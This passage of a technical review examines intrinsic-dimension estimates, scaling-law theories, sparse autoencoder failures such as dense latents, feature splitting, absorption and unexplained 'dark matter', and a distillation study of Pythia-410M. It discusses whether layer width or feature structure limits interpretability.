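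They then looked for what does change, using 10,000 prompts and three models of width 4,096. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts. For example, if a point's two nearest neighbours move from distances of 1 and 2 to distances of 9 and 10, the ratio falls from 2 to 1.11, and a TwoNN estimate from that point alone rises from 1.4 to 9.5. The estimates also closely followed the entropy of the variance shares, rising and falling in the same layers. The exponential of this entropy is the soft rank, so the well-known rise and fall may mostly reflect variance spreading over more directions and then concentrating again.

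The estimates can still be informative, even though the proof rules out reading them literally. Dimension is strictly defined at vanishingly small distances, which no sample reaches. A sheet of paper is three-dimensional, but points scattered over it give an estimate near 2. If a network layer stretches the sheet's thickness a thousandfold, the dimension stays the same but the estimate rises towards 3. A higher estimate can therefore reflect a real change of shape at the distances between sampled points.

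Sharma and Kaplan found TwoNN fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions, but typically too low beyond that. Schulte and Rügamer show that the shortfall grows drastically with the true dimension. Halving the typical distance between neighbours in 20 dimensions takes about a million times as many points, so in a realistic sample even the nearest neighbour is far away, and the density is unlikely to be constant over that distance. The similar peaks in Mabrok's six models might partly reflect this underestimation, as he applied the same estimators to samples of the same size.

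Noise can raise the estimated dimension. If it shifts every vector on a ring slightly in all 2,048 directions, the cloud has 2,048 dimensions at distances smaller than the noise and about one at larger distances. TwoNN is the most sensitive to noise because it uses the shortest distances. GRIDE can avoid this problem by using larger neighbourhoods, but it must then assume constant density over a larger region.

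Token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, may not form a manifold. Mabrok cites statistical tests by Robinson and colleagues that reject the hypothesis that they do, and his own MLE values for these embeddings were inflated. Repeated tokens can also produce identical vectors, which makes $r_1$ zero and the ratio undefined.

### Changes during training

Some of these problems matter less if one compares a model with itself on the same data. *Less is More* (2025) does this with a local version of TwoNN, which removes duplicate vectors, applies the estimator to the 64 or 128 nearest neighbours of each token, and averages the results. Fine-tuning the language model RoBERTa on dialogues lowered its local dimension on unseen dialogues from the same collection by an average of 1.19 standard deviations, but shifted it by only about 0.1 on Wikipedia and Reddit text.

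The same paper looked at grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early and starts to generalise only much later. Its experiments used a small transformer of width 128, trained to add numbers modulo 197, so that 155 plus 88 gives 46. In every run, the transformer soon answered the training examples correctly, but it learned to answer new ones only when the training set contained more than 20% of all possible sums. The mean local dimension on the training data rose at first in all runs, then fell substantially in those that generalised, at about the time their accuracy on new sums began to improve.

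A drop in intrinsic dimension could reveal a switch from memorising to generalising without any test data. It would also fit the idea that a shared solution replaces separately stored examples. But nobody measured the features in these networks, and a change in how the variance spreads could also lower the estimate. In an emotion recognition task, the dimension fell, then rose again as the model began to overfit. Language models don't show a simple decline either. Joshi and colleagues followed Pythia models through training and found that the pattern of dimension rising and then falling across layers emerged gradually.

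Intrinsic dimension may also help predict which sequences a model memorises. Arnold (2025), in *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, sampled sequences of 150 tokens from the training data of GPT-Neo models with 0.1 to 6 billion parameters, gave each model the start of a sequence, and checked whether it reproduced the rest word for word. Among sequences that occurred fewer than ten times in the training data, every model was more likely to memorise those with a lower dimension. For sequences that occurred 10 to 100 times, the larger models showed the same pattern more weakly, while small models memorised slightly more of the high-dimensional sequences. For sequences that occurred more than 100 times, dimension hardly mattered.

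Arnold's intrinsic dimension describes the text more than the model that memorised it, because he computed it from the embeddings of a different language model, BERT, treating the 150 tokens of each sequence as a cloud of points. Boilerplate from a website's privacy policy has a dimension of 2.1, while a travel description has 9.1. Boilerplate is easy to predict and tends to exist in many slightly different versions, which his count of exact duplicates leaves out. The models may therefore have been trained on text like the low-dimensional sequences more often than the counts suggest.

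### Dimension as a limit on scaling

The boldest claim about intrinsic dimension is that it determines how quickly loss falls as models grow. Sharma and Kaplan assume that a network maps its data onto a manifold of dimension $d$ and uses its $P$ parameters to divide the manifold into about $P$ cells. The side of each cell is then about $P^{-1/d}$. A ReLU network fits a nearly linear function in each cell, which leaves an error proportional to the square of the side. The loss grows with the square of the error, so

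$$\text{loss}\;\propto\;\left(P^{-1/d}\right)^4=P^{-4/d}$$

Halving the side of every cell in $d$ dimensions takes $2^d$ times as many parameters, which is a factor of 16 in four dimensions and about a million in twenty. If this is right, it gives the feature hypothesis a precise form, because the dimension of what the model represents would make finer resolution require more parameters than any realistic model has. It would still not explain why features are mixed, because the argument concerns how precisely a network resolves its inputs, and two features can have overlapping directions at any resolution.

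In controlled experiments, Sharma and Kaplan trained networks of many sizes to imitate random networks with 2 to 19 inputs. The loss exponent $\alpha$ closely matched the theory's prediction of $4/d$, with $d$ measured from the final-layer activations. They also added the outputs of two functions, one with three inputs and one with six. The measured dimension was close to the sum of the two functions' dimensions, but the exponent depended only on the larger one, since a network can learn each function separately. Therefore $4/d$ is a lower bound on the exponent. Language presumably has many such separable parts, so its measured dimension could be much larger than the one that matters for loss.

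The test on language models is inconclusive. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* reported an exponent of 0.076, which implies a dimension of 53. The estimate of more than 90 for GPT-2 small is compatible with the lower bound but well above 53. An estimate of 20 contradicts the theory with this exponent, because it would require an exponent of at least 0.2. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that 0.076 is too low because the large models behind it had too little training data, and that Chinchilla's exponent is easier to interpret geometrically. Chinchilla's exponent of 0.35 implies a dimension of 11, so an estimate of 20 would be compatible with the bound.

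The factor of 4 is also uncertain. It becomes 2 if the network's output is constant within each cell, and *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* also uses 2. Depending on the factor and the exponent, the implied dimension ranges from 6 to 53, while measurements for GPT-2 small alone range from 7 to more than 90. These ranges are so wide that almost any result would fit. *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (2024) derives an exponent of $2/d$ for transformers and compares it with the GPT-2 and Pythia families, but it estimates $d$ from token embeddings, where the manifold assumption is weakest.

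*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extends the argument to the number of training examples. With $T$ examples on the manifold, the distance from a new input to the nearest example is about $T^{-1/d}$, so more data and more parameters should lower the loss with similar exponents. In support of this, changing the images in a dataset altered the exponents, but merging its classes did not. The relation between exponent and measured dimension was less clear on standard image datasets than in the teacher experiments.

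Bahri and colleagues also describe a regime in which dimension plays no role. If the dataset is fixed and the network is very wide, random variation between trained networks adds an error proportional to $1/m$, where $m$ is the width. Superposition also predicts an error proportional to $1/m$, so an exponent of 1 alone does not identify the cause.

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) present a newer theory that predicts how loss depends on the amount of training data without using a manifold. They use two properties of the text. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and the other is how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the context gets longer. Their formula has no free parameters and closely matched the exponents of GPT-2 and LLaMA-style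 models that they trained on two datasets. They write that no earlier theory could predict these exponents quantitatively for a modern language model. The theory covers only the amount of training data, so dimension might still affect how loss depends on the parameter count.

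## Features that are active most of the time or occupy several dimensions

The intrinsic dimension of a cloud of activations doesn't show how often each feature is active or how many dimensions it spans. SAEs are trained to find individual features, but their design assumes that those features are rare and one-dimensional. Training limits how many latents are active at once, and each latent has a single direction. A feature that breaks either assumption may appear in the dictionary as an odd latent or as many latents, or it may be missing.

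### Dense latents come in opposed pairs

Sun and colleagues studied an SAE with 16,384 latents for a late layer of Gemma 2 2B. About a hundred of these latents are dense, meaning that each is active on more than 10% of tokens, so on average at least ten of them are active on each token.

Until recently it was unclear whether dense latents were by-products of SAE optimisation, and some researchers added penalties to the training loss to get rid of them. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found position latents in GPT-2 small, an early sign that at least some dense latents are real. The deletion test described earlier is stronger evidence, because SAEs retrained without the dense latents' subspace formed far fewer of them, at dictionary sizes of both 16,384 and 32,768. The number of dense latents levelled off within about the first 100,000 training steps, so longer training does not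 remove them.

Most dense latents have a partner that points in nearly the opposite direction. To measure this, Sun and colleagues compared each latent $i$ with every other latent $j$ and took

$$s_i=\max_{j\ne i}\;\cos(e_i,e_j)\,\cos(d_i,d_j)$$

where $e$ and $d$ are the latents' encoder and decoder directions. An exactly opposed pair scores 1, because the two cosines are both −1. Most latents that are active on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9. Two identical latents would also score 1, but the SAEs contained no such duplicates. The same trend appeared in GPT-2 small and in a second type of SAE.

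An SAE needs pairs like these to reconstruct a value that varies in both directions around its average. Suppose a model stores position along one direction, from 0 at the start of the text to 1 at the end. The SAE's bias can supply the average of ½, which leaves a value between −½ and ½. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so one latent must represent the late half of the text and an opposite one the early half. The number of dense latents can therefore be up to twice the number of dense directions. The two densest latents in GPT-2 small look like such a pair, as one rises through the text and the other falls.

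### What the dense directions carry

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six classes, using an automatic test for each.

| Class | What the latents track | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 |
| Context-binding | The topic currently under discussion | Steering shifts the topic as expected in over 75% of the cases where it changes |
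| Nullspace | How uncertain the prediction is, in some cases | Over a fifth of the encoder direction lies where the output layer barely reads |
| Alphabet | First letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share it |
| Meaningful word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to other words | Word class predicts activity with an AUC above 0.75 |
| Principal component | The direction of greatest variance | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

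Nullspace latents show why a model might need a dense feature at any size. Only 0.4% of all latents in the late layer are classed as nullspace latents, but they make up 40% of the dense ones. Their directions have almost no effect on the output layer, so they have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. They can still act through normalisation, which divides the whole activation vector by a measure of its length before the output layer. A large component in one of these directions therefore shrinks the other components, and so the token scores. If two candidate tokens have scores of 4 and 0, for example, the first gets a probability of 98%. Halving both scores reduces this to 88%.

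When the researchers removed one such pair of latents, the model's predictions became more certain. The effect was much smaller when they held the normalisation fixed. Since a model has to set its confidence at every token, extra width would not make this signal rare. But some other nullspace latents had almost no effect on confidence.

Alphabet latents are weaker evidence for the feature hypothesis, because their density depends partly on how finely the SAE divides the tokens. A latent that promotes tokens beginning with R is active on 16% of tokens, while one that promotes tokens beginning with "br" is active on only 0.6%. A dictionary with more latents for letter combinations might have fewer dense latents.

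Context-binding latents track different things in different texts. In one text, one latent of a pair was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two latents separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations along these directions and asked a second language model whether the continuation resembled passages where the latent had been active. For the eleven most successful pairs, the second model was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when those passages came from the same text and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

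These directions may work like registers, in which the model stores different content for each text, although the experiment can't rule out that they represent a fixed property too abstract to name. If they are registers, neither more width nor a better readout would give them a constant meaning. A researcher would also have to find out what the model had stored in them for each text.

More than half of the dense latents remain unexplained, and Sun and colleagues suspect that some are noisy sums of sparse features. The older suspicion that dense latents are training artefacts may therefore be right for some of them. Even where dense latents span a real subspace, their individual directions may be arbitrary, because they are active together so often that the sparsity penalty differs little between one set of axes and another. Similarly, two always-active features with normally distributed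 values produce a round cloud with no distinguishable axes.

### Circles and the latents that cover them

The circles of days and months that Engels, Michaud and colleagues found violate the other assumption, that a feature has one direction. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they replaced only the circular part of an activation with the same part from another prompt. According to Shi and colleagues, this had most of the effect of replacing the whole layer's activation. GPT-2 small also has clean circles, but it correctly answers only 8 of 49 prompts about days and 10 of 144 about months, so a clean circle does not always mean that a model can use it. Some circles may also be a way of saving space, like the ring of months in Prieto and colleagues' word experiment, which disappeared at greater widths.

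Shi and colleagues describe a counting task that gives better evidence of a curved representation with a function. The language model represents the number of characters along a curve and manipulates that curve to do the task. If the curve is part of the computation, a wider layer might not straighten it.

An SAE can cover a circle in two ways. It can use two opposed pairs of latents as axes for the plane, or it can place many latents around the circle, each active on a short arc. The sparsity penalty favours the arcs. Suppose that the penalty is the sum of the latents' activations and that an ideal encoder always uses the two latents nearest to a point on a circle of radius 1. With $n$ evenly spaced latents, the average penalty is

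$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}$$

or 1.27 for four latents, 1.05 for eight and 1.006 for twenty-four. In every case the reconstruction is perfect, so the additional latents only make the description cheaper.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that real SAEs mix the two solutions, which they call dilution. Shi and colleagues report that the experiments covered five types of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B. The explained variance of a manifold kept rising as the researchers allowed more latents, and levelled off only when the latents far outnumbered the dimensions the manifold occupies. On a manifold of years, most SAEs had some latents for particular final digits and others for particular decades.

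A researcher who looks at a decade latent alone would probably label it correctly but miss the manifold. Recovering the manifold requires finding out which latents belong together. The similarity of decoder directions failed to separate the latents for colours, days and temperatures, but statistics on which latents were active together did separate them. The manifolds themselves are less certain, because the evidence for their shape comes from plots of template sentences at one layer.

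### How one latent becomes eleven

Larger dictionaries also divide features that are not thought to be circular. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized Anthropic model. The smallest SAE had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones, a pattern called feature splitting. Other latents in the larger dictionaries, such as a group for earthquakes, had no counterpart in the smallest, so enlarging a dictionary also adds concepts that were missing.

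The dictionary size at which a concept gets its own latent depends largely on how common the concept is. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a dictionary was more than 50% likely to include a concept once the concept's frequency passed a threshold slightly below one over the number of live latents. (Live latents are those that were active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest dictionary had about 12 million of them, and the other 65% of its latents were dead.) A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens should therefore need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

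Splitting may reveal finer features in the model, but the SAE objective can also favour splitting when there are no finer features to find. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues with only two features, each a round cloud of points in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 random latents had a lower total loss than the best dictionary of two. The comparison is a little unfair, because each cloud varies in all 100 dimensions and the larger dictionary's additional latents describe that variation. Even so, looking at the 1,000 latents would not reveal that the data had two features.

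A related failure, absorption, leaves a latent with unexplained gaps. Suppose that the diary network represents "dog" along $w_1$ and "poodle" along a perpendicular direction $w_2$, each with value 1. Every poodle is a dog, so an entry about a poodle gives the vector $w_1+w_2$. An SAE that matches the network uses both latents for it, at a penalty of 2. But the SAE can also move a share $\delta$ of the dog direction into the poodle latent. The decoder directions are then

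$$d_{\text{dog}}=w_1,\qquad d_{\text{poodle}}=w_2+\delta w_1$$

and the dog latent's activation on poodles falls to $1-\delta$. The reconstruction is still exact, because $(1-\delta)w_1+w_2+\delta w_1=w_1+w_2$, and the penalty is now $2-\delta$. At $\delta=1$ the dog latent is silent on all poodles. Some SAEs weight the penalty by the length of the decoder direction, which makes it 1.41 at $\delta=1$, still well below 2.

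Chanin and colleagues found an example of absorption in Gemma 2 2B. A latent for words beginning with S did not activate on "short". A separate latent for "short" carried the first-letter information, and removing that latent greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. Average absorption rates in this spelling task reached about 35% and rose with dictionary size.

The tool alone causes this failure, which neither of the two main hypotheses explains. The dog and poodle directions are perpendicular and one-dimensional, so the network has enough dimensions to represent both separately, and a linear probe along $w_1$ would read "dog" perfectly.

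### When a manifold takes over the dictionary

Splitting matters more if it uses up latents that would otherwise find new features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat this as a problem of dividing a fixed number of latents, $N$, among features. They assume that each feature has its own subspace, perpendicular to all the others, and that each latent serves only one feature. The loss then splits into separate terms:

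$$\text{loss}=\sum_i p_i\,L(n_i),\qquad \sum_i n_i=N$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, $n_i$ is the number of latents it receives, and $L$ is the remaining loss on that feature when it is active.

If each feature is a single direction that is either on or off, one latent is enough and a second adds nothing. The best SAE gives one latent to each of the $N$ most frequent features. Suppose that frequencies fall as

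$$p_i\propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$$

The loss then falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, and a dictionary of any size finds as many features as it has latents.

For a manifold, additional latents can keep lowering the loss, for example by covering a circle with shorter arcs. Michaud and colleagues model this as $L(n)\propto n^{-\beta}$, with the same $\beta$ for every feature. One more latent on feature $i$ then lowers the total loss by an amount proportional to $p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$. In the best allocation this gain is the same for every feature that has any latents, which gives

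$$n_i\propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}\propto i^{-\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

The last feature to be found is roughly the one for which this formula gives a single latent.

If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, then $\gamma$ is below 1. The sum of $i^{-\gamma}$ grows without limit as the dictionary reaches more features, so the share that goes to the most frequent feature shrinks towards zero. The number of features found, $D$, grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the sum approaches a fixed value instead, and the most frequent manifold keeps a fixed share of the dictionary however large it becomes. In that case

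$$D\propto N^{1/\gamma}=N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.25$, for example, the exponent is 1.25/1.5, or about 0.83. Up to a constant factor, a dictionary of 1 million latents then finds 100,000 features and one of 100 million finds about 4.6 million, so the number of features per latent falls from 0.1 to 0.046. If the last feature gets exactly one latent, the constant is about a quarter, and the larger dictionary would find about 1.2 million features. The most frequent manifold alone would take up about 19 million of that dictionary's latents.

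A single manifold is enough to cause the problem. In a separate simulation, Michaud and colleagues made the most frequent feature a manifold and the rest on-off directions, with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta$ far below $\alpha$. A dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features. Each on-off feature needs one latent, so about 97 million latents represented the manifold.

This would be a serious obstacle for interpretability, and it would come from the shape of the features, as the feature hypothesis predicts. But the calculation also assumes that the subspaces never overlap, so it ignores crowding. The latents are misallocated even though the model has unlimited width.

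### Whether real dictionaries are affected

The same paper provides the most important counter-evidence. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on spheres of radius 1, the loss on some of the higher-dimensional ones kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents, and $\beta$ was only about 0.05 in six to eight dimensions. When they let the points' distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, probably one for each direction along each axis, like the opposed pairs of dense latents.

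A likely reason is that an SAE latent switches on at a fixed threshold. A latent with a threshold of 0.9 is active within 26° of its direction when the point has radius 1. At radius 2 it is active within 63°, and at radius 0.5 it is never active. So a latent cannot cover the same short arc at every radius. Features in language models probably do vary in strength, and Michaud and colleagues consider this the best argument that manifolds are harmless for SAE scaling. But SAEs used far more latents on the real manifolds in Llama-3.1-8B than those manifolds have dimensions, so the toy result may be too optimistic.

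Nobody knows the value of $\alpha$ for real features. In two Gemma 2 dictionaries, latent frequency falls with rank, with slopes of −0.74 and −0.57 on a logarithmic plot. Michaud and colleagues suggest that $\alpha$ might therefore be 0.5 to 0.7. By their definition, however, the slope should be $-(1+\alpha)$, which makes $\alpha$ negative. Any positive $\beta$ would then be large enough to avoid the problem. Both estimates assume that each feature has one latent, but feature splitting and absorption violate that assumption.

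In the model of Michaud and colleagues, the frequency of the rarest feature found should fall as $N^{-(1+\alpha)}$ in the harmless regime and as $N^{-(1+\beta)}$ in the harmful one. Templeton and colleagues found that the frequency of the rarest concept found in Claude 3 Sonnet fell roughly as $1/N$ over an elevenfold range of live latents. The smaller of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ would therefore be close to zero, but the measurement doesn't show which one is smaller, so it doesn't settle which regime applies either.

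If many latents covered one low-dimensional manifold, neighbouring latents would point in almost the same direction, so another test is to look for such neighbours. With 24 latents on a circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.97. Few latents in Gemma 2 dictionaries had neighbours that close. Some dictionaries contained 10 to 100 latents above this value, but in the one that the researchers inspected, the nearest neighbour of each was dead. Many of the live ones were active on single digits or letters. The researchers wonder whether the SAE had begun to cover a manifold there and then lost some of the latents. They do not determine which regime real SAEs are in.

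### The variance that SAEs fail to rebuild

Even very large dictionaries leave a good part of the activations unexplained. The three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, so up to 35% was missing. Researchers call the missing part dark matter. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, extrapolated how it shrinks. Shi and colleagues give the fitted share of unexplained variance for a dictionary of $N$ latents as

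$$0.186+2.708\,N^{-0.317}$$

This figure is 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million. If the trend continued, no dictionary of this type would get below about 19%. That floor is an extrapolation beyond the sizes anyone trained, and a curve that keeps falling slowly could look much the same over the measured range.

One explanation is that language models have an enormous number of very rare features. Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs in their largest dictionary, although the model could list all of them. A missing latent doesn't prove that the reconstruction lacks the concept, since latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. But specialised dictionaries also support this explanation. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text alone. These SAEs left a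 smaller error than general-purpose dictionaries, and less of it was linearly predictable from the activations. They presumably had enough latents to represent medical features that are too rare for a general dictionary.

The competing explanation is that part of the activation has a structure that an SAE represents poorly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* also needed a constant term to fit its errors, and suggested that activations might contain a dense component resembling random noise. Enlarging an SAE's dictionary helps very little on normally distributed noise. Shi and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.04 for such noise and 0.26 for GPT-2 small, which imply that doubling the dictionary reduces the error by about 3% and 16% respectively.

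To separate the explanations, Engels, Smith and Tegmark tried to predict the SAE's error from the activation vector. If the dictionary lacks a feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others, a linear map can compute that feature's contribution to the error exactly. Depending on the SAE, the best linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the error vector's variance, averaged over coordinates. This linear part shrank as dictionaries grew. In the two middle layers they studied most closely, the nonlinear part stayed nearly constant when the number of active latents was fixed.

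They concluded that the shrinking part consists of missing features and that the nonlinear part probably contains few of them. New SAEs trained on the nonlinear part did slightly worse than those trained on the linear part. They left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54%, and their latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. The length of the nonlinear error was also harder to predict. For perpendicular features that are each 0 or 1, the squared length of their sum is the number of active features, which is a linear function of the vector. No linear function gives the squared length for a ring around zero, because its average over the ring equals its value at the centre, so it can't separate points on the ring from a blank input. The difficulty of predicting the length is therefore what one would expect if some of the nonlinear error came from manifolds, though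 it doesn't identify any.

Superposition makes this division less clear, because missing one-dimensional features can also produce error that counts as nonlinear. Suppose that missing features carry a fifth of the variance and that both missing and known features are spread evenly over all directions. The best linear prediction of the error is then one fifth of the activation vector, and it explains only a fifth of the error's variance. The other four fifths would count as nonlinear, although they come entirely from missing one-dimensional features. But in that case the nonlinear part should have shrunk from about 21% to 17% of the total variance between 16,384 and a million latents, and it stayed constant. The predicted error should also have been parallel to the activation vector, but the measured cosine similarity was about 0.5. Rare features are therefore unlikely to explain all of the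 nonlinear error, though they may explain more of it than the term "nonlinear" suggests.

The weakness of one-step encoders that Vompa pointed out seems to explain little of this error. Engels, Smith and Tegmark kept the learned directions but replaced the encoder with an iterative method that picks latents one after another. The total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. If crowding does cause this error, better decoding with the same dictionary is not enough to remove it. Restoring the nonlinear part recovered about as much of the model's lost performance as its size would suggest, so it can't be ignored as harmless noise.

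## Tests of whether model size or the features set the limit

An SAE's reconstruction error can come from crowding, manifolds or faults in the SAE, so it doesn't show which limit applies. A better test changes one quantity at a time and checks whether particular features become easier to read. The table compares the size hypothesis, that the layer is too narrow for its features, with the feature hypothesis, that the features are dense or span several dimensions.

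| What changes | Size hypothesis | Feature hypothesis | Result that fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width, at fixed data and depth | Interference on a given feature falls | The feature stays as dense as before and spans as many dimensions | Lower loss, more features represented |
| Training data, at fixed width | Overlap stays the same, or grows as the model learns more features | No change | Lower loss, fewer memorised examples |
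| Depth, at fixed width | No relief, perhaps more crowding | No change | Lower loss |
| Dictionary size, on a fixed model | Rarer features get latents, but the network's interference is the same | Dense latents remain, and manifolds take up more latents | Smaller SAE error, more specific latents |

Changing the width is the most informative test. But interference falls only if the number of active features grows more slowly than the width, so an unchanged measurement is evidence against crowding only if the researcher has also counted the active features. For a multi-dimensional feature, such as a circle representing the days of the week, the test is whether the shape persists as width increases. If the circle separated into perpendicular directions in wider models, that would support the size hypothesis. If it persisted at every width, that would support the feature hypothesis.

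Neither hypothesis predicts that more data alone will make features easier to separate. If it does, this is probably because the model had been storing training examples.

Varying depth helps to test whether a model is limited by its width or its parameter count. One could compare a deep, narrow model with a shallow, wide one with the same number of non-embedding parameters. If the same features are easier to read in the shallow model, width matters more than parameter count. The comparison must exclude features that only the deeper model has enough layers to compute.

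A larger dictionary cannot test either version, because the model stays the same. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, a position paper that borrows ideas from statistical physics, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) distinguish the limit on resolution set by the network's finite resources from the limit set by the researcher's tool. Feature splitting in a larger dictionary changes only the tool's resolution. They argue that the tool should be no finer than the structure the network has learned.

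### Distilling Pythia-410M into narrower students

In the preprint *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) came closest to testing width in a language model. They used distillation, which trains a student network to reproduce a teacher's predicted probabilities. The teacher was Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers of width 1,024. The five students also had 24 layers, but their widths ranged from 128 to 1,024.

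They also trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on three of the teacher's layers. At layer 12, 28,665 latents were live, and 218.3 were active on an average token. Taking these as the number of features $n$ and the number of active features $k$, they calculated a critical width of

$$k\ln\frac nk = 218.3\times\ln\frac{28{,}665}{218.3}\approx 1{,}065$$

which is the expression from compressed sensing. Since 1,065 is more than 1,024, they concluded that even the teacher is too narrow for all its features. A student of width 128 would have room for 3,446 features and would have to drop the other 25,219.

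To predict the loss, they ranked the latents' importance by mean squared activation and assumed that each student drops the least important ones. They then fitted the observed losses as 8.97 times the predicted loss plus a constant.

| Student width | Parameters | Final loss, nats per token | Loss above the full-width student | Predicted cost of dropped features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18 million | 1.320 | 0.734 | 0.713 |
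| 256 | 45 million | 1.008 | 0.422 | 0.359 |
| 512 | 127 million | 0.733 | 0.147 | 0.100 |
| 768 | 247 million | 0.652 | 0.066 | 0.014 |
| 1,024 | 405 million | 0.586 | 0 | 0.001 |

The fit has an $R^2$ of 0.993, but the two narrowest students account for most of the variation. At width 768, the student's loss is 0.066 nats higher than the full-width student's, nearly five times the predicted increase. One reason may be that the formula counts only dropped features and ignores interference among those the student keeps. In Guo and colleagues' toy model, that interference still causes substantial loss at the critical width.

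Before fitting the language model, Sarkar and Deka tested the formula on the toy model of superposition in 48 configurations. Its predictions correlated with the measured losses at 0.93, which is decent support for the formula when $n$ and $k$ are known. But they tested only one language model, so the experiment doesn't show that the critical width of language models scales as $k\ln(n/k)$.

### The loss that width cannot explain

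The student of width 1,024 has the same architecture as the teacher, so a copy of the teacher's weights would bring its loss to zero. Its loss of 0.586 nats therefore can't come from a lack of width. Sarkar and Deka call this part of the loss an architectural baseline, which is hard to reconcile with the two architectures being identical. They also describe the nonzero loss as consistent with a critical width above 1,024, although by their own formula dropped features account for only 0.001 nats.

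Short training is a more likely cause. Each student saw about 490 million tokens, compared with roughly 300 billion for the teacher. Training the narrowest student for another 10,000 steps beyond the original 30,000 lowered its loss by 2.8%, so it was still improving. If incomplete training raises the loss more at some widths than at others, subtracting the same constant from every loss does not isolate the effect of width.

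The same five losses also fit a smooth curve that Sarkar and Deka report,

$$11.6\,m^{-0.47}+0.13$$

with an $R^2$ of 0.998. This curve has no critical width, and its constant is 0.13 instead of 0.586. It has three fitted numbers and the other fit has two, so with only five students neither has a clear advantage. They disagree much more about a student of width 2,048. The smooth curve gives a loss of about 0.45, while the version with a critical width gives about 0.6, no better than at 1,024. Training one student wider than its teacher would be a cheap way to choose between them, although a wider network might also do better simply because it learns faster.

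Even a perfect fit would not separate the effect of width from that of parameter count, because the two grow together. From the narrowest student to the widest, width grows eightfold and the number of parameters outside the embeddings grows 64-fold, from 4.7 million to 302 million. The experiment shows that smaller students imitate the teacher less well, which fits both hypotheses.

### A critical width that depends on the SAE

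The conclusion that the teacher is too narrow rests on a 4% gap between the critical width, 1,065, and the teacher's width, 1,024. If 208 latents were active on average instead of 218, the gap would disappear. With 100 active latents, the critical width would be about 566, just over half the teacher's width. The number of active latents depends on the strength of the SAE's sparsity penalty, which the researchers choose.

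The other input, the number of live latents, cannot exceed the dictionary size. At layer 12 it is 87% of that maximum, so it probably reflects the dictionary more than the teacher. With $k$ unchanged, halving the number of live latents would give a critical width of 914, and doubling it would give 1,216. The formula's constant factor is also too uncertain for a comparison this close.

Sarkar and Deka say that the result is robust because layers 8 and 16 give similar critical widths, 1,147 and 1,186. But all three SAEs had the same dictionary size and penalty. For layer 8, they also report two different numbers of active latents, about 7,400 in their description of training and 234.9 in their table of measurements. The higher number would give a critical width of about 10,600.

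The argument also has a logical problem, because the latents come from the teacher's own activations, which have 1,024 dimensions. If all 28,665 latents are features that a decoder can read back, then 1,024 dimensions are evidently enough for them. If the formula gives a larger number of dimensions, either its constant is wrong or some of the latents are not separable features. If the teacher does represent 28,665 features in 1,024 dimensions, that already implies it uses superposition.

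The formula is not useful for dense features either. If every feature were always active, $k$ would equal $n$ and the formula would give a critical width of zero, but the features would need one dimension each. The experiment therefore does not test the feature hypothesis.

### Six concepts at width 128

To check what the narrow students had lost, Sarkar and Deka then trained linear probes at layer 12 to recognise questions, French, code, sports, legal text and medical text, using 4,000 passages for each concept. At width 128, accuracy was within 3 percentage points of the teacher's for all six. It fell from 99.4% to 98.9% for French and from 96.5% to 94.1% for sports, and rose from 84.0% to 86.9% for code. With 800 test passages per concept, most of these differences are about as large as the sampling error.

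They infer that the loss comes from thousands of fine-grained features, each of little importance, while broad concepts survive. That may well be right, but they did not probe any fine-grained features. Their probes also used activation vectors averaged over a whole passage. Averaging removes much of the interference that varies from token to token, so a concept that is easy to read from the average can still be hard to read at a single position. Broad topics are easy to recognise from vocabulary, so even an untrained network of width 128 might pass some of these tests, since averaging its random word vectors roughly preserves which words occur.

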